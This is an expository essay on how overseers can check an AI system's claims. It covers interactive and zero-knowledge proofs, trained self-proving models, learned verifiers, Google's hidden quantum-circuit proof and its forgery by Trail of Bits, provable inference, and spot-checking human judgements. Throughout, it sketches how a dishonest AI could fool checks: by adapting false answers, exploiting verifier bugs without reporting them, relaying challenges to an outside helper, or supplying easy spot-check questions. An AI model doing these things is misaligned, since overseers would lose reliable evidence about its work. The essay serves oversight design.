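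The proof starts from a problem of the kind that the assumption provides. Each k-bit input whose answer is "yes" is padded with zeros until it is 2^(2^k) bits long, so a 4-bit input grows to 65,536 bits. Relative to this new length, checking a solution is fast, so the padded problem belongs to NP, but solving it is still slow. The padding also makes inputs that could have the answer "yes" extremely rare and easy to recognise. Only 30 of all the strings of up to 65,536 bits have the right form.

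Suppose a fast procedure could find witnesses for this problem by putting yes-or-no questions to a system that decides it. We could then run the procedure without the system. The answer to any question about a string of the wrong form is "no", and for the 30 remaining strings we could try every combination of answers. There are 2^30 combinations, about a billion, which is less than the square of 65,536, so trying them all still counts as fast in this theory. One combination is entirely correct, so if a witness exists, one of the runs will produce it, and anyone can verify it. The padded problem would then be easy to solve without the system, which contradicts the assumption.

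Under a somewhat stronger assumption, which also rules out fast methods that toss coins, Bellare and Goldwasser show that some problem in NP has no competitive interactive proof either. A system could then decide every case of this problem correctly and still be unable to prove its answers to a sceptic, however cleverly the sceptic chose the questions.

The padded problem is artificial, but the paper also offers a natural candidate, which uses squares modulo N. A number x is a square modulo N if some whole number's square leaves remainder x when divided by N. For example, 30 is a square modulo 91 because 11² is 121, which leaves remainder 30, but 10 is not.

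A system that can only tell squares from non-squares can prove that 10 is not a square, using the same method as for the networks. The verifier squares a random number, tosses a secret coin to decide whether to multiply the result by 10, and sends the remainder after dividing by 91. If the random number is 4, the verifier sends either 16 or 69 (the remainder of 160). Because 16 is a square and 69 isn't, the system can tell whether the verifier multiplied by 10. If 10 were a square, both messages would be random squares, and the system would have to guess.

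The same system has no known way to prove that 30 *is* a square. The obvious witness is its root, 11, and the known proofs require the ability to factor N. Bellare and Goldwasser note that the difficulty disappears when N has only a few prime factors. Since 91 has two, the example illustrates the roles but not the difficulty. They left the question open for general N.

Claims that something doesn't exist raise a similar problem. To prove by sum-check that a formula has no solution, the prover has to calculate sums at the verifier's random challenges, which generally aren't zero even when the final total is. Knowing that there are no solutions doesn't give the prover these sums. Bellare and Goldwasser observe that every known interactive proof for the hardest claims of this type needs a prover that can do more than decide whether the claims are true.

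These theorems concern worst cases and don't show that any particular AI system is in this position. Still, before treating a failed proof as a sign of bluffing, the overseer should ask what an honest system would have needed to calculate to pass.

### Program checkers

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) applies the same idea to ordinary software. A program checker tests a single answer by running the program on further inputs. It approves the answer if the program is right on all inputs, and reports a fault with high probability if the answer is wrong. The check doesn't depend on how the program works, and approval of one answer doesn't guarantee that the program is right on other inputs.

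Suppose a program decides whether two networks are the same up to renumbering. If it outputs "different", the checker plays the coin game with the program as the prover. If it outputs "same", the checker uses the program to find a renumbering. The checker attaches a distinctive tail to point 1 of the first network, then tries the same tail on each point of the second in turn, running the program each time to test whether the networks still match. When the program outputs "same", the checker keeps that pair and repeats the process for each remaining point, using a different tail for each. For six points this takes at most 21 queries, and the checker can inspect the finished renumbering directly.

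Checkers have an advantage over general verifiers because they assume that each answer depends only on the current question. A program with no memory can't adjust a false answer to fit the checker's earlier questions. AI systems usually see the whole conversation, so an overseer who wants this advantage should put each question to a fresh copy. Even with this advantage, Bellare and Goldwasser show that, under their stronger assumption, some problems in NP have no checker.

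### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between answering correctly and proving the answer in a trained model. They call a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound for every question, but the model's success at proving its answers is an average over typical questions.

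Their test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 91 and 35 the answer is 7, and the proof consists of 2 and −5. The verifier checks that 7 divides both 91 and 35, and that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. This equation means that any common divisor of 91 and 35 must also divide 7, so none can exceed 7. The proof is a single message and the verifier asks no questions, so it is a witness in the ordinary sense. The theory also covers longer exchanges.

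The researchers trained small language models, with 6.3 million parameters, in several ways and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

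The model in the second row was right but had no valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. Euclid's algorithm finds these proofs quickly, so complexity theory doesn't explain the gap. The model had not learned to produce the proofs, and better training removed most of the gap. The models also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the training examples had shown, so the training taught them more than how to copy out the steps.

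An overseer should also interpret a failed proof differently depending on the system. Of 1,000 answers from the model in the second row, 397 would have no valid proof, and 385 of those (97%) would be right. The model in the last row would leave 40 answers unproved, and 26 of those (65%) would be right.

This approach needs a verifier for each task, and in these experiments it also needed a separate model for each. It also needs training examples. If an honest prover can run in reasonable time, one can record its proofs. Otherwise, one can sometimes choose a solution first and build a question around it, but Amit and colleagues warn that the model may then learn patterns in how the questions were built.

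Training against automatic verifiers has since become common. In the current version of the paper, Amit and colleagues describe one widely used form for large language models, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, as an implementation of their reward method. But this training mostly improves the answers, so a user who later asks the model a new question doesn't automatically get a proof with the reply.

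### Verifiers that learn their questions

Nobody knows how to write a sound verifier by hand for a task like checking that a program does what its description says. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) instead train a neural network to learn what to ask the prover, which is also a neural network. Training rewards the verifier for reaching the right verdict and the prover for getting its claims accepted, true or not. They prove that a sound and complete protocol corresponds to an equilibrium of this game, roughly a state in which the verifier asks the best questions it can, given that the prover will adapt to them.

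In their main experiment, the provers were copies of GPT-4o, and the verifier, the weaker GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a short Python program was correct. For each problem, the researchers took two human solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. The verifier's accuracy after training was around 11% higher when it could question one or two provers than when it trained alone. There were also fewer programs that it misjudged on every one of ten attempts, a rough measure of how often a prover can reliably fool it.

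Part of that advantage may reflect a weak baseline. The solo verifier had learned to reject too often, and its accuracy rose considerably once the researchers changed the training to correct this. The same change had little effect on the interactive protocols' average accuracy, though it made every protocol more reliable on its worst cases.

The more basic limitation is that the equilibrium theorem doesn't say that training will reach the equilibrium. A learned verifier has an error rate measured against the provers it has met, and a new prover may find a weakness that they missed. Hammond and Adam-Day themselves caution against treating the method as a guarantee of safety, and note that it involves training a strong model partly to mislead a weaker one. (Other researchers have used similar games to make a model's solutions easier for people to read.)

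### A human verifier who makes mistakes

Classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, which people don't. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, work out what has to hold for a fallible person to question a language model and still get a guarantee. The claim and any records it refers to must stay fixed during the review, and each check that counts as evidence needs three numbers, set in advance:

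- q, the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, whatever the model replies
- c, the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly
- a, the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply when the claim is true

A false claim then passes the check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If q is 50% and c is 99%, this is 50.5%. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once the product of these probabilities over all passed checks falls below a chosen limit, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim then stays within the limit, even if the model adapts its replies to the conversation so far. The person accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over all the checks, provided they have time for enough checks.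 So each extra check makes false acceptance less likely but gives a true claim another chance to fail.

Their example of a favourable case is checking a matrix product, such as the claim that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 51),

where semicolons separate rows. The last entry should be 50. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the reviewer picks a random column of zeros and ones, say (0, 1), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, the second matrix turns it into (6, 8) and the first turns that into (22, 50). The right-hand side gives (22, 51), which exposes the error. Two of the four possible columns would do so here, and for any wrong product at least half of them do.

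For larger matrices, Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication that takes the same total effort. They aim to accept a false product at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. The five checks meet both targets, with bounds of 3.3% and 91.1%. The full multiplication misses the first target, at 6.2%, because they assume that a person gets such a long calculation right only 93.8% of the time. The comparison depends heavily on such assumptions. If they halve the mental load of the full multiplication, it also meets both targets.

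Random questioning works less well on the running example, a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, draws one at random and checks it against the original records. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks just one, each check has a 2% chance of finding the error. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 149 passed checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, while checking every requirement once would take only 50. Sum-check avoids this problem because its arithmetic spreads a single error over almost all the possible questions. Most everyday claims have no such structure, so an error can be confined to one place, where random questions will usually miss it.

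A model's replies can influence what a person finds suspicious, so following up on whatever looks suspicious is not a reliable remedy on its own. Zhang and colleagues allow such questions as long as the reviewer also asks a truly random one with a fixed probability in each round. The guarantee then depends only on the random questions.

The value of c is probably the hardest to establish. It has to hold after the person has read the model's reply, even one written to confuse them, so measuring accuracy with cooperative models isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they varied so widely that the combined verdict was unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' own simulations, a second language model took the reviewer's place, and the questions came from hard exams. Answers that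 the model did not revise under questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No human took part, so the simulations don't estimate c for a real reviewer.

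## Checking that a system holds a secret it must not reveal

An honest answer can prove a claim and still give away something valuable. A system can show that it knows the factors of 91 by finding a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 91. But in RSA, a widely used encryption and signature scheme, a number like this serves as a signature. If the overseer had presented 10 as random but calculated it from a payment order, the system's answer would sign the payment, even though it never revealed the factors 7 and 13. Zero-knowledge proofs prevent leaks of this kind.

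### What the verifier could have written alone

A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff made this precise by requiring that for every efficient verifier, however it behaves, there is an efficient program, called a simulator, that writes out complete conversations between that verifier and the prover. The simulator doesn't know the secret, yet its conversations must be indistinguishable from real ones to anyone with a realistic amount of computing power. The verifier could then have run the simulator instead of talking to the prover, so the real conversation can't have given it any useful information about the secret.

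The coin game with two networks almost meets this standard. A verifier that follows the rules knows which network it picked, so it can write down the correct answer before asking. But a verifier that breaks the rules could send a list of links it found elsewhere and learn from the answer which network the list matches, which it might not have been able to work out alone. To prevent this, the protocol has to make the verifier prove that it produced the list itself.

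### Schnorr's protocol

In 1989, the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a protocol for proving knowledge of a secret exponent. A small version uses the prime p = 23 and the base g = 2. Dividing the powers of 2 by 23 gives remainders that repeat every q = 11 steps, because 2^11 = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1.

Suppose the system's secret is 7. It publishes the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23, which is 13. Anyone can recover the 7 by trying all eleven exponents, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. The system proves that it knows the secret as follows.

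1. It picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and sends the remainder of 2^3, which is 8.
2. The overseer picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 4.
3. The system multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its random number, which gives 4 × 7 + 3 = 31. It sends the remainder on division by 11, which is 9.
4. The overseer checks that 2^9 and 8 × 13^4 leave the same remainder on division by 23. Both leave 6, so the overseer accepts.

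The check works because 13 is the remainder of 2^7 and 8 is the remainder of 2^3. So 8 × 13^4 leaves the same remainder as 2^31, which leaves the same remainder as 2^9 because the powers repeat every 11 steps. The random number, 3, hides the secret in the response. To find 3 from 8, the overseer would have to solve the same kind of problem as finding 7 from 13.

A simulator can write such a conversation without knowing the secret by starting at the end. It picks a challenge, say 5, and a response, say 6, then calculates the first message that makes the check succeed, which is 16. Both 2^6 and 16 × 13^5 leave a remainder of 18. The overseer would accept 121 conversations, one for each combination of first message and challenge. If both sides choose at random, the real protocol produces each of the 121 equally often, and so does the simulator. A conversation therefore contains no information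 about the secret beyond what can already be worked out from the public value 13.

This argument assumes that the overseer picks the challenge at random. If the overseer can choose it after studying the first message, the simulator has to guess the challenge in advance and start again whenever it guesses wrong. This takes about eleven attempts here, but is infeasible with 2^256 possible challenges. Some variants of the protocol solve this problem, for example by making the overseer commit to the challenge, in sealed form, before seeing the first message.

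Anyone can fake this conversation, but it convinces the overseer because the system had to send the 8 before it received the challenge, 4. Someone who reads the log afterwards can't verify this order. A log of an interactive zero-knowledge proof is therefore no evidence to a regulator or a court unless they trust the person who chose the challenges.

### Getting the secret back out

The claim "some exponent turns 2 into 13" is true whether or not the system knows the exponent, much as SHA-512 has collisions that nobody can find. Soundness alone would only assure the overseer that the claim is true, so this protocol must also be a proof of knowledge, which shows that the system holds the exponent.

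Cryptographers show that a protocol is a proof of knowledge by describing an extractor, an efficient program that obtains the secret from any prover that passes the check often enough. Unlike an ordinary verifier, the extractor can rewind the prover to an earlier state and continue with a different question.

In the example, the extractor first lets the conversation run, with first message 8, challenge 4 and response 9. It then rewinds the system to the moment after it sent the 8 and gives it the challenge 1 instead. The random number is still 3, so the response is 1 × 7 + 3 = 10. The extractor now has two equations, in which only remainders on division by 11 matter:

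- 4 × secret + random number = 9
- 1 × secret + random number = 10

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3 × secret = −1, and −1 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. The only number from 0 to 10 that fits is 7, since 3 × 7 = 21, which also leaves a remainder of 10.

A system without the secret can still pass by luck. It can prepare one conversation the way the simulator does, send the 16 and pass if the challenge is 5. The chance of this is 1/11, which is the protocol's knowledge error, the pass rate that a prover can reach without the extractor having to succeed. In the definition by Bellare and Goldreich, if a prover passes with probability p and the knowledge error is κ, the extractor's average running time may grow at most in proportion to 1/(p − κ), apart from a moderate factor that depends on the size of the problem. The extractor therefore finds the secret quickly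 when a system answers six of the eleven challenges, but may take a long time when the system barely beats 1/11.

Ten rounds in a row reduce the knowledge error to 1 in 11^10, or about 1 in 26 billion. Practical versions use so many possible challenges that one round is enough.

The extractor is normally used only to prove theorems, because a verifier can't rewind a bank card. But anyone who can save an AI model's state, including the state of its random number generator, can restore it and ask a second question. The protocol therefore protects a secret from people who can only send the system messages, but not from the company that runs it. It also doesn't protect a system that uses the same random number twice. Sony made this mistake with a related signature scheme, and in 2010 hackers used it to work out a key that protected the PlayStation 3.

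A system with internet access could pass the check without knowing the secret, by forwarding each challenge to someone who does and relaying the replies. The proof would then show only that the system and its helper together know the secret. To show that the system itself knows it, the overseer has to cut off the system's outside connections during the check.

### Removing the conversation

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to make such proofs without a live verifier. The prover calculates the challenge by hashing its first message and the public data. Since it can't predict the hash, it can't choose the first message to suit the challenge. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the proof later, so the prover can publish the proof as a file.

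A toy rule for computing the challenge multiplies the first message by 3, adds the public value 13, and takes the remainder on division by 11. If the first message is 8, the sum is 37 and the challenge is 4. The system computes the response 9, as before, and publishes the pair (8, 9).

A bluffer who doesn't know the secret can easily cheat the toy version. Suppose the bluffer prepares conversations for the challenge 5. A response of 0 requires a first message of 6, but the rule turns 6 into the challenge 9, so this attempt fails. A response of 1 requires a first message of 12, which the rule turns into 5, so the second attempt produces a valid proof, (12, 1).

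A live overseer sees each failed attempt, but with the Fiat–Shamir method a bluffer can fail in private and try as many times as its computers allow. The chance of success per attempt must therefore be many orders of magnitude smaller than the one in a million that might be enough for a live check. The security argument also treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is.

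### Google's hidden circuits

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, used the Fiat–Shamir method. Google had designed quantum circuits that would greatly reduce the computing resources needed to break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum, once large enough quantum computers exist. The paper reports the resources the attack would need but does not include the circuits.

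They argue that defenders need to know what resources an attack would require, because a community that overestimates them may put off switching to safer cryptography. Publishing the circuits could help attackers, but publishing figures without evidence would look unscientific and could damage confidence in a currency whose value partly depends on it. Other researchers had suggested zero-knowledge proofs for reporting security holes, but mostly tried them on holes that were already public, whereas Google used one for a new attack.

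In this kind of cryptography, the private key is a number k, and the public key is the point on the curve that results from adding a fixed point to itself k times. (Points on an elliptic curve have their own rule for addition.) A quantum method called Shor's algorithm can recover k, and most of its work consists of adding points. The proof covers only a circuit for one such addition. Google made two versions, one that saves memory and one that saves operations. For the memory-saving version, the proved statement is that Google possesses a circuit, identified by a published hash, that

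- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory,
- uses at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time, and at most 17 million operations in all, and
- adds points correctly on the curve secp256k1 for all 9,024 inputs in a sample that the circuit's own contents determine.

The figures in the paper's abstract are for the whole attack.

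| | Memory-saving version | Operation-saving version |
|---|---|---|
| One point addition (proved) | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates |
| Whole attack (calculated from the row above) | 1,200 qubits, 90 million Toffoli gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million Toffoli gates |

Readers can check the step from the first row to the second. Babbush and colleagues handle the key in blocks of 16 bits, which reduces the attack to 28 point additions. Looking up precalculated points adds 3 × 2^16, or 196,608, Toffoli gates to each addition. The memory-saving version therefore needs 28 × 2,896,608, or about 81 million gates, which is within the stated 90 million. The other version needs about 64 million. The blocks add 16 qubits to each version, for totals of 1,191 and 1,441.

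The paper's most alarming estimate is that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could recover a key in about nine minutes. This estimate depends on further assumptions, including that hardware errors occur once in 1,000 operations and that the machine has done the first half of the calculation before it receives the public key. The zero-knowledge proof doesn't support these assumptions, so a reader could accept the proof completely and still doubt the estimate.

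### How the proof works

Google made the proof with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs an ordinary program on a secret input and proves that the program produced a certain output. If the program adds two numbers and the output is 5, the proof shows that the secret inputs add up to 5 but not whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google's program takes the circuit as its secret input. It calculates the circuit's hash, generates the 9,024 test inputs, simulates the circuit on each, and counts the Toffoli gates, averaging over the tests. If any result is wrong or a total exceeds its limit, there is no proof. Google restricted its circuits to a type that an ordinary computer can simulate.

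The circuit doesn't have to be right on every input. If it maps 1% of the points incorrectly, Shor's algorithm fails at most 1% more often, and an attacker can run it again. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass 9,024 independent tests with probability at most 0.99^9,024, which is about 1 in 2^130.

That many tests are needed because the circuit determines its own test inputs, by the Fiat–Shamir method. A cheat could make a trivial change to a faulty circuit, get a fresh set of inputs and try again. With that many tests, the cheat's chance of success would be only about 1 in 2^70 even after 2^60 attempts, which is more than a billion billion. If a live verifier chose the inputs instead, 1,375 tests would reduce the risk to one in a million.

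The same approach would work for many secrets that an AI system might hold. If a system says it has found an input that crashes a hospital's software, the overseer can write a program that runs the software on a secret input and reports whether it crashed. The system then supplies a proof that the program reported a crash. The approach requires a claim that a program can check, so it doesn't work for secrets whose value only humans can judge.

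A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't hide what the statement being proved reveals. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of their statement reveals two features of their method, which they considered unsurprising because other recent work had used them too.

### A false proof that passed

In April, about two weeks after the publication, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof of a circuit that appeared to beat both of Google's. According to the company's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the circuit needed 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification code accepted the proof.

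The circuit did not exist as described. Trail of Bits had found bugs in Google's checking program that made it undercount resource-intensive Toffoli gates and accept steps that no quantum computer can perform. Trail of Bits itself counted almost 6 million Toffoli gates in its circuit.

The cryptography had worked as intended. The proof correctly showed that some secret input had made Google's program report these figures, but the program was faulty and the figures did not describe the circuit accurately. Secrecy made the fault more serious, because readers of an ordinary paper could have examined the circuit and found the hidden gates. A claim of zero gates is so implausible that experts would have suspected a bug, but if the forgers had claimed 2 million, slightly fewer than Google did, nobody could have seen from the proof that anything was wrong.

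Google patched the code. As Trail of Bits point out, the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims, since a flaw that lets others cheat doesn't show that Google did. But until the repair, the proof gave outsiders little reason beyond Google's word to believe it had the circuits. If Google had kept the checking program secret as well as the circuits, the bugs might have gone unnoticed.

### How long the secret lasted

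On 1 June 2026, Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which describes circuits of about the same size as Google's. They need 1,192 or 1,446 qubits for a point addition, around 1.5% more than Google's, and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He also released the code, so anyone can now check that such circuits exist by building them and testing them on random inputs.

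Craig Gidney, a co-author of Google's paper who had found the improved method a year earlier, responded the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he writes that the secret lasted "almost exactly two months" and that the team had not expected it to last the year. Four months before the proofs appeared, Google had published a way to multiply numbers with less memory for a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of point addition. Schrottenloher had read the earlier papers and combined the ideas.

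Gidney thinks that such secrets would leak quickly even without this clue, and gives three reasons:

- Announcing a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Google's paper had already prompted a public competition to design better point-addition circuits.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. The statistician George Dantzig famously solved two open problems because he mistook them for homework.
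- A proof of knowledge shows criminals and spies whom to threaten. If quantum computers capable of the attack already existed, he writes, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew how to make it drastically cheaper.

Gidney concludes that researchers should publish such results openly, because the proofs bring negligible benefits. This contradicts the paper he co-signed, which describes withholding the circuits as a matter of public responsibility. On the evidence so far, Gidney's argument is stronger for this kind of secret, because moving a cryptocurrency to new cryptography is slow and a two-month delay gives defenders little extra time.

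His reasons apply less well to other secrets. The first two hardly apply to a private key, because learning that someone holds one doesn't help anyone guess it. They matter for designs, methods and dangerous recipes, which another team or AI system could rediscover. An overseer can avoid much of the publicity by asking for the proof in private. The third reason applies to any valuable secret, and an AI system known to hold one becomes a target for theft.

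### Proving which model gave an answer

A system's operator may also want to keep the system itself secret. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, so their customers can't tell which model answered a question. A reseller might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the reply.

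Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one set of weights. For each request, it can produce a zero-knowledge proof that those weights generated the reply. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the question and the reply, without seeing the weights.

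The proof does not show whether the reply is true. If a model outputs the false claim that 91 is prime, FlashProve can certify that the model produced that output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) calls this a fundamental limit of the guarantee.

Proof of origin can still support a belief indirectly, by showing that a track record applies to a new answer. A record such as 180 correct answers out of 200 applies only to the model that produced it, and the provider could replace that model without telling the overseer. If the proofs for the 200 test answers and the new answer are all tied to the same fingerprint, the overseer knows that the same weights produced them all.

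Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights to calculate each token (a word or piece of a word). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100, a common AI chip, processes about 110 tokens per second. The fingerprint takes 39 minutes to prepare and is enough for about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds.

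*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's top speed works out to about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. But making the proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, so proving every reply would take far too much computation for most uses.

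Random checks would cost much less. The provider makes each proof after the reply, so an overseer could choose which replies the provider has to prove after receiving them. If the provider had used a different model for one reply in ten, 50 random checks would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. Proving one reply in a hundred would still nearly double the provider's computing bill, but for a large service 50 proofs a day would cost almost nothing.

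The prototype isn't ready for this. Radar Digital lists several restrictions:

- The context, meaning the text that the model can take into account, is limited to 1,024 tokens, far less than commercial models allow.
- The proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. A provider that serves a different version can't prove its replies.
- The model must always choose the most likely next token, whereas many services add some randomness.

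The reports also differ on how much one proof covers. Pogorelec describes a proof for "one specific reply", but according to Radar Digital, each proof in the tests verified one token calculated from a context of 1,024 tokens. If that is right, the 110 tokens per second are mostly context, and a long reply could need many proofs. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

FlashProve's developers took more care over the checking program than Google had. Claude helped to build the system, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the developers used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol's main guarantees. FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one for daily use and a slow one verified as sound in Lean. The two agreed on every test proof, but there is no formal proof that they always will. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version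 and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone has to compare them by hand.

The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. This puts the provider at more risk than the overseer, because a sound verifier rejects false proofs wherever they come from, but zero knowledge depends on the prover hiding its secrets properly. A bug in the prover could leak the weights, just as reusing a random number in Schnorr's protocol leaks the exponent.

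### Before relying on a proof

An overseer who receives a zero-knowledge proof can't examine the evidence behind it, so the checking has to concentrate on everything around it.

1. Is the proved statement the claim that matters? The overseer should write both down and list every step between them. For the secret input that crashes the hospital's software, one step is that the hospital runs the same version as the checking program. For Schnorr's protocol, it is that the number 13 really belongs to the account in question.
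2. Is the checking program sound? The overseer should write it or commission it independently of the system, keep it as short as possible, and pay someone to try to get a false statement accepted. If the stakes are high, a second verifier, written separately, is worth the extra time. An AI system that gains from acceptance may search for bugs as thoroughly as Trail of Bits did, and has no reason to report them.
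3. Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold? The final step of Google's proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge it, as Babbush and colleagues acknowledge. FlashProve uses hash functions instead, which Anthropic says will withstand quantum computers, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Assumptions can also fail without a quantum computer, if someone finds a better method of attack. An overseer should therefore record when each proof arrived. If a method of forgery appears later, a proof with a reliable earlier date is still good evidence, unless someone may have known the method in secret, but a new proof of the same type is worth nothing.

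## Checking claims that rest on human judgement, experiments or databases

Suppose an AI system reads the 1,000 passages of a contract and reports that at least 900 of them are clear. Only a human reviewer can judge whether a passage is clear, and the overseer has no formula for working out the reviewer's answers. The reviewer is therefore an oracle, like a laboratory test or the web. Asking about all 1,000 passages would take as much effort as doing the task without the system, so the overseer wants to ask about far fewer.

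### Why classical proofs need a formula

Sum-check doesn't work here. In its last step, the verifier evaluates a formula g at random inputs, such as (5, 3), although the sum only uses inputs of 0 and 1. If the reviewer's answers replace g, the overseer has to ask about passage (5, 3), which doesn't exist.

An overseer can extend a table of answers to other numbers, but this requires every answer in the table. Suppose a contract has four passages, numbered (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the reviewer's answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means "clear". The simplest formula that gives these answers for passage (x, y) is 1 − y + xy, which equals 13 at (5, 3). Changing any of the four answers changes the 13, so the overseer needs all four to calculate it. With 1,000 passages, the overseer would need all 1,000 answers for this one step.

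A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold whatever oracle the computation uses. AI safety researchers became interested in debate between two systems partly because it relativizes, whereas the theorem that IP = PSPACE does not. In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi looked for proofs that need only one system.

They found one solution for oracles that can answer at points like (5, 3). If the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the overseer needs only one query, although the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. The owner of a database could offer such answers as a service, because any table extends to a formula in the way shown above, but a human reviewer can't answer at such points.

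### When one wrong answer changes the result

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no method can save many oracle queries on every computation. To see why, consider the artificial claim that an even number of the 1,000 passages are clear. If the claim is true, changing any one answer makes it false.

Suppose the claim that 500 passages are clear is true, and an honest system can always convince an overseer who asks the reviewer about only 100 passages. If the reviewer's answer then changes on one passage chosen at random, say number 612, the claim becomes false. A dishonest system can still run the honest system's program with the old answer for passage 612 and send exactly the messages that would have convinced the overseer before the change.

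The overseer can notice the difference only by asking about passage 612, which has a 10% chance of being among the 100. The dishonest system therefore succeeds at least 90% of the time. To reduce its chance of success to less than one in three, the overseer would have to ask about at least 667 passages.

The theorem also covers provers with limited computing power, so cryptography doesn't remove the problem. But it assumes that the oracle's answers are random and independent. Real answers have patterns that an overseer may be able to use, so a method might still work for a particular oracle even though the theorem rules out one that works for every oracle.

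### Robust computations

Many useful results don't depend on any single answer. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The overseer can then rely on spot checks. Suppose the result can be false only if more than 5% of the answers are wrong. If it is false, each random check has a less than 95% chance of missing a wrong answer, and the chance that 90 checks all miss is below 0.95^90, or just under 1%. Ninety checks would be enough even for a million questions. If the computation tolerates only 1% wrong answers, the overseer needs 459 checks for the same confidence.

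Random checks are more likely to expose a false total when it is further from the truth. If only 840 passages of the contract are clear, the system has to misreport at least 60 to claim 900, which is 6% of the answers. If 890 are clear, ten false answers are enough, and 90 checks catch one only about 60% of the time. The overseer doesn't know which case applies, so passing 90 checks is good evidence that at least 850 passages are clear, but not that 900 are.

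Some claims are not robust at all. Chen and colleagues introduce their problem with a contract in which every passage has to be correct. Taken literally, the claim that a contract meets this standard is false if even one passage is wrong. A procedure with a decisive last question has the same weakness. If 1,000 questions about a company's records lead up to "did it break the law?", a wrong answer to that last question changes the verdict. The overseer could ask it in many versions and take the majority answer, but it would take about 110 versions for the whole procedure to tolerate 5% wrong answers. It takes less work to put the last question to the reviewer every time and spot-check the rest.

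The theory also assumes that an honest system can query the oracle. In practice, a system that reads a contract would probably predict the reviewer's answers, because asking the reviewer would defeat the purpose of using the system. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, it passes 90 checks in a row only 40% of the time. The overseer could instead make 300 checks and allow up to eight disagreements. An honest system with that accuracy would then fail about 0.4% of the time, and a system with more than 5% wrong answers would pass less than 3.5% of the time.

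### When the system supplies the questions

A spot check only works if the overseer knows what question 612 is. In the contract, it is about the 612th passage, but in an investigation, later questions depend on earlier answers. If the reviewer judges that a payment was a bribe, the next question may be whether a director knew about it. The overseer can't work out question 612 without answering many of the earlier ones, so it has to ask the system what the question is. A dishonest system can then pass the check by supplying an easy question and answering it truthfully.

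If the questions depend only on the documents, Chen and colleagues add a second proof that the system derived the questions correctly. That step involves no oracle, so classical methods work.

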